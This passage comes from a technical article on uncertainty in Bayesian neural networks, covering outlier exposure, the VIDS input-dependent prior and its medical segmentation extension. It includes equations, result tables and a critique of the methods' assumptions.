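Without outliers, the Laplace approximation was no better than the single network it started from. Adding outliers cut its error on CIFAR-10 by more than half under three of the four likelihoods. With a none class, the error of a stochastic-gradient version of HMC also fell by more than half, from 60.3% to 25.0%.

These results support the suspicion about training data, but they also show that the outliers mattered much more than Bayesian averaging. A single network with Outlier Exposure came close to the best Laplace model on CIFAR-10, and the ensemble with a none class beat it.

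Ordinary accuracy mostly fell only slightly. With a none class, the Laplace model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.8% to 94.0%. Soft labels lowered accuracy more, from 76.6% to 72.3% on CIFAR-100. The Dirichlet likelihood contains the logarithm of each probability in the label, which is undefined for an ordinary label because every class but one has probability zero.

Although the none class was generally the best detector, it was less well calibrated than the other three likelihoods on corrupted photographs. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that corruption makes a familiar object look more like an outlier, which moves probability from the correct class to the none class. The model's probabilities then partly reflect how unusual the image is, when the user wants to know what it shows.

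Bayesian averaging may still help far from both the training images and the outliers. In a two-dimensional example, an ordinary network trained with outliers drawn from a square was overconfident well outside that square. The Laplace versions were less overconfident there, which is consistent with the earlier theorems about ReLU networks.

### How much the choice of examples matters

To reduce reliance on real photographs, Kristiadi and colleagues repeated the training with artificial outliers, which they made by scrambling the pixels of training images, blurring the result and changing its contrast. The Laplace model with a none class then wrongly accepted 26.4% of unfamiliar inputs on CIFAR-10 and 64.5% on CIFAR-100. Both rates are much lower than with no outliers but higher than with ImageNet photographs, particularly on CIFAR-100.

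A poor combination of outliers and likelihood can make detection worse than using no outliers. For networks trained on SVHN's house numbers, the plain Laplace model wrongly accepted 17.1% of unfamiliar inputs. Soft labels reduced this to 1.0% when the outliers were ImageNet images but raised it to 93.7% when they were noise.

The method thus assumes that future unfamiliar inputs will resemble the examples closely enough for the network to generalise to them. Large collections of varied photographs make this plausible for everyday images. Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear where to find such a collection for specialised uses such as medical analysis. The same assumption failed for Li and colleagues' classifier, which learned to reject bottles after seeing cups but did badly on hamsters.

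### Letting the prior depend on the test input

At NeurIPS 2025, Slavutsky and Blei presented variational inference under distribution shifts (VIDS), a method that needs no collected outliers. It uses a different prior for each test input $x^*$.

Slavutsky and Blei motivate their work by noting that a standard BNN's posterior over weights does not depend on $x^*$. They conclude that a new test input "does not affect the predictive uncertainty". Fischer and Özkan Elsen (2026) make the same inference in *VIDS-Seg*, a later medical application, where they write that the standard formulation cannot raise uncertainty for a distant input.

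The premise is correct but the conclusion does not follow. A prediction depends on both the weights and the input, so the same distribution over weights can produce agreement at one input and disagreement at another. In a linear model whose weights have posterior covariance $S$, the variance of the prediction is

$$\mathrm{Var}[w^\top x^*] = x^{*\top} S\, x^*$$

which changes with $x^*$ although $S$ does not. The Gaussian process with an RBF kernel likewise had a fixed prior, yet its variance rose away from the training point.

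A weaker version of the motivation is sound. A standard BNN's uncertainty is not guaranteed to rise for an unfamiliar input, as the periodic prior showed, so one might want a prior that makes it rise.

### What the adaptive prior favours

For a classifier, VIDS defines its prior through an energy function, which sums over all possible labels $y$:

$$E(w) = \sum_{y}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y\mid x_i, w) + \log p(y\mid x^*, w)\Big], \qquad p(w\mid x_{1:n}, x^*)\propto e^{E(w)}$$

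The last term has the same form as the Outlier Exposure likelihood. It treats the test input as if it had appeared once with every label, so the prior favours weights that give all classes equal probability for that input. Unlike Outlier Exposure, VIDS applies this term to every test input, whether or not it resembles the training data, and to the training inputs as well. The model ends up uncertain about an input unless the real training labels outweigh this effect.

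Slavutsky and Blei's example of a logistic regression shows how this works. Let the second of its two features be constant in training, with its value centred at zero. Neither the training labels nor the training part of the energy then favours one value of its coefficient $\beta_2$ over another. For a test input at which the feature has moved by $d$, write the model's raw output as

$$z = m + \beta_2 d$$

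where $m$ is the part that the training data determine. The test term then gives $z$ a density proportional to $s(z)\,s(-z)$, where $s$ is the logistic function. This is the standard logistic distribution, and it implies that the predicted probability $s(z)$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. On average the model predicts 50%, whatever $m$ is.

The adaptive prior therefore produces uncertainty in a new direction by narrowing the distribution over weights, not by widening it, as Fischer and Özkan Elsen describe it. Before the test input arrives, $\beta_2$ can take any value, and the prior is too wide to normalise. The test term then rules out coefficients that would make the prediction at $x^*$ extremely confident.

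The formula favors low confidence on familiar inputs. With ten classes, the prior counts each training image once with every label, and the likelihood counts it once more with the correct label. The correct label therefore gets two of the eleven counts, so a network flexible enough to fit any probabilities would have the highest posterior density when it gave the correct class a probability of only 18%.

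In practice VIDS weakens the prior. On CIFAR-10, Slavutsky and Blei multiplied the KL term in their variational objective by 0.001, which is like counting each true label a thousand times. This weighting raises the 18% to 99%. The single term for $x^*$ then has almost no influence in directions that the training labels constrain, but it still matters in directions they leave free, like the one in the example.

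For regression, the energy averages over possible answers in a chosen range, using a Gaussian of fixed width centred on the prediction. This favours predictions near the middle of the range, which is an odd way to express uncertainty.

### Simulating shifts from the training data

Computing a separate posterior for every test input would be far too slow, so VIDS starts from a trained network and treats only its last layer as uncertain. A second network takes a summary of the training features and the features of $x^*$, and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over the last layer's weights.

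The second network has to learn from examples of shifted data, which are normally unavailable. Slavutsky and Blei create them by drawing small random samples from the training set, with replacement. Small samples are more likely than large ones to contain, by chance, a mix of examples unlike the whole set. They call these samples synthetic environments, and add a penalty when the model performs much better in some than in others.

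They prove that with enough samples, at least one will probably come close to the true test distribution. The proof divides the input space into bins and assumes that the test distribution puts little or no probability on bins without training data. For ten bins and a total error of 0.5, its bound on the number of samples exceeds $10^{16}$ at 95% probability, even when the test and training distributions are the same. This bound is very loose, but the experiments used only 10 to 30 environments.

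The assumption about bins is a more serious limitation, because it excludes the shift that motivated the method. Resampling the training set can change how often known kinds of input occur, but it can't create new kinds, so a feature that never varies in the training set won't vary in the resampled data either.

### Results for VIDS

Slavutsky and Blei compared VIDS with DUL, DUE and SNGP, three methods that relate uncertainty to distance from the training data. Two of the tests used artificial data. In the regression test, training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, test inputs lay between 0 and 1, and the noise grew with the input. In the classification test, the training set had no inputs between 0.3 and 0.7.

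| Method | Regression: root-mean-square error | Classification: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIDS | 0.068 | 90.0% | 0.011 |
| DUL | 0.081 | 90.0% | 0.018 |
| DUE | 0.110 | 88.0% | 0.034 |
| SNGP | 0.488 | 84.4% | 0.099 |

VIDS was uncertain in the gap and confident at the edges, as desired. But the test suits its prior unusually well, because the true probability of class 1 rises from 12% at one side of the gap to 88% at the other and is exactly 50% in the middle. A prior that favours 50% is therefore close to correct there.

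VIDS also had the highest accuracy in six image tests, three with corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and three with pictures of celebrities' faces. These tests are less informative about uncertainty because they reported accuracy. The comparison left out deep ensembles and standard BNNs, and it didn't test the adaptive prior separately from the rest of the method.

The CIFAR-10 networks were trained on 5,000 images, a tenth of which were corrupted. The same corruption affected nine tenths of the test images. Resampling the training images can only partly imitate this change in proportions. A random sample of 20 training images contains two corrupted ones on average and has about a 4% chance of containing five or more. The chance of 18 or more, which would match the test set, is below $10^{-15}$.

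### From adult to infant hearts

Fischer and Özkan Elsen's extension, published in August 2026, is a more realistic test. They trained networks to outline the heart's left ventricle in ultrasound images of adults only, then tested them on 5,796 images of children. The main network, a U-Net, stays fixed after ordinary training. Their method, VIDS-Seg, puts a distribution only on the small final layer, which assigns each pixel to the ventricle or the background.

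All the methods outlined the ventricle well in children over one year old, with Dice scores above 0.90. The Dice score measures overlap with an expert's outline, and 1 is a perfect match. On the 304 images of infants, the scores fell to about 0.84 or 0.85. VIDS-Seg was no more accurate than the others, so the comparison is mainly about its uncertainty. The table shows how closely each method's map of uncertain pixels matched its map of errors, measured by normalised cross-correlation, where 1 is a perfect match. PHiSeg is designed to represent disagreement between human annotators.

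| Method | Older children | Infants | Older children, temperature-scaled | Infants, temperature-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHiSeg | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| VIDS-Seg | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

VIDS-Seg located its errors best in both groups, and temperature scaling did not close the gap. Its outlines also gave more accurate estimates of how much blood the infants' hearts pumped with each beat. These estimates identified infants with poor heart function with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for the ensemble and 0.81 for PHiSeg.

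This is good evidence that VIDS-Seg is useful, but weaker evidence that its prior responds to unfamiliar patients. Cross-correlation measures where the uncertainty lies within an image and ignores its overall level, so a model that was no more uncertain about infants than about teenagers could score as well. VIDS-Seg's lead over the ensemble was also slightly larger for older children, whom the networks handled well, than for infants. The synthetic environments contained only adults. Comparing VIDS-Seg with a version that has the same final layer but an ordinary fixed prior would show how much the adaptive prior adds.

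### Whether to ignore a new direction or doubt it

EmpCov and VIDS have opposite effects on predictions when a feature that never varied in training changes. For the earlier logistic regression, the table shows the average prediction as this constant feature moves away from its training value. We assume that the rest of the input gives class 1 a probability of 88%. The ordinary prior gives the constant feature's coefficient a variance of 1, and EmpCov gives it a variance of 0.0001.

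| Distance moved | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gaussian prior | 88% | 88% | 84% | 72% | 58% |
| EmpCov | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| VIDS | 88% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With the ordinary prior, predictions become less certain gradually as the feature shifts, even though the prior's formula doesn't depend on the test input. With EmpCov, their certainty barely changes. With VIDS, they lose all confidence as soon as the feature shifts, because the energy doesn't limit a coefficient that the training data leave unconstrained. A little variation in the training data, or any limit on the weights, would make that loss more gradual. The practical version of VIDS only approximates this posterior, so its behaviour may be less extreme.

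EmpCov is appropriate if the constant feature is a pixel in the black margin of an ultrasound image. A bright speck there is unrelated to the heart, so greater uncertainty would be a false alarm. But suppose the feature is the patient's age, and every patient in the training set was 50. With EmpCov, the model would give a newborn the same confident prediction as a 50-year-old with otherwise identical measurements. The greater uncertainty under VIDS is appropriate here, because the relation between the measurements and the disease may be different in infants.

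In both cases the training data are a column of identical numbers, so the modeller has to make the choice through the prior. A modeller who knows what each feature means could set the prior variance one feature at a time, making it small for the margin and large for age. This is practical for a table of patient records but much harder for a photograph, where the constant directions are unnamed combinations of thousands of pixels.
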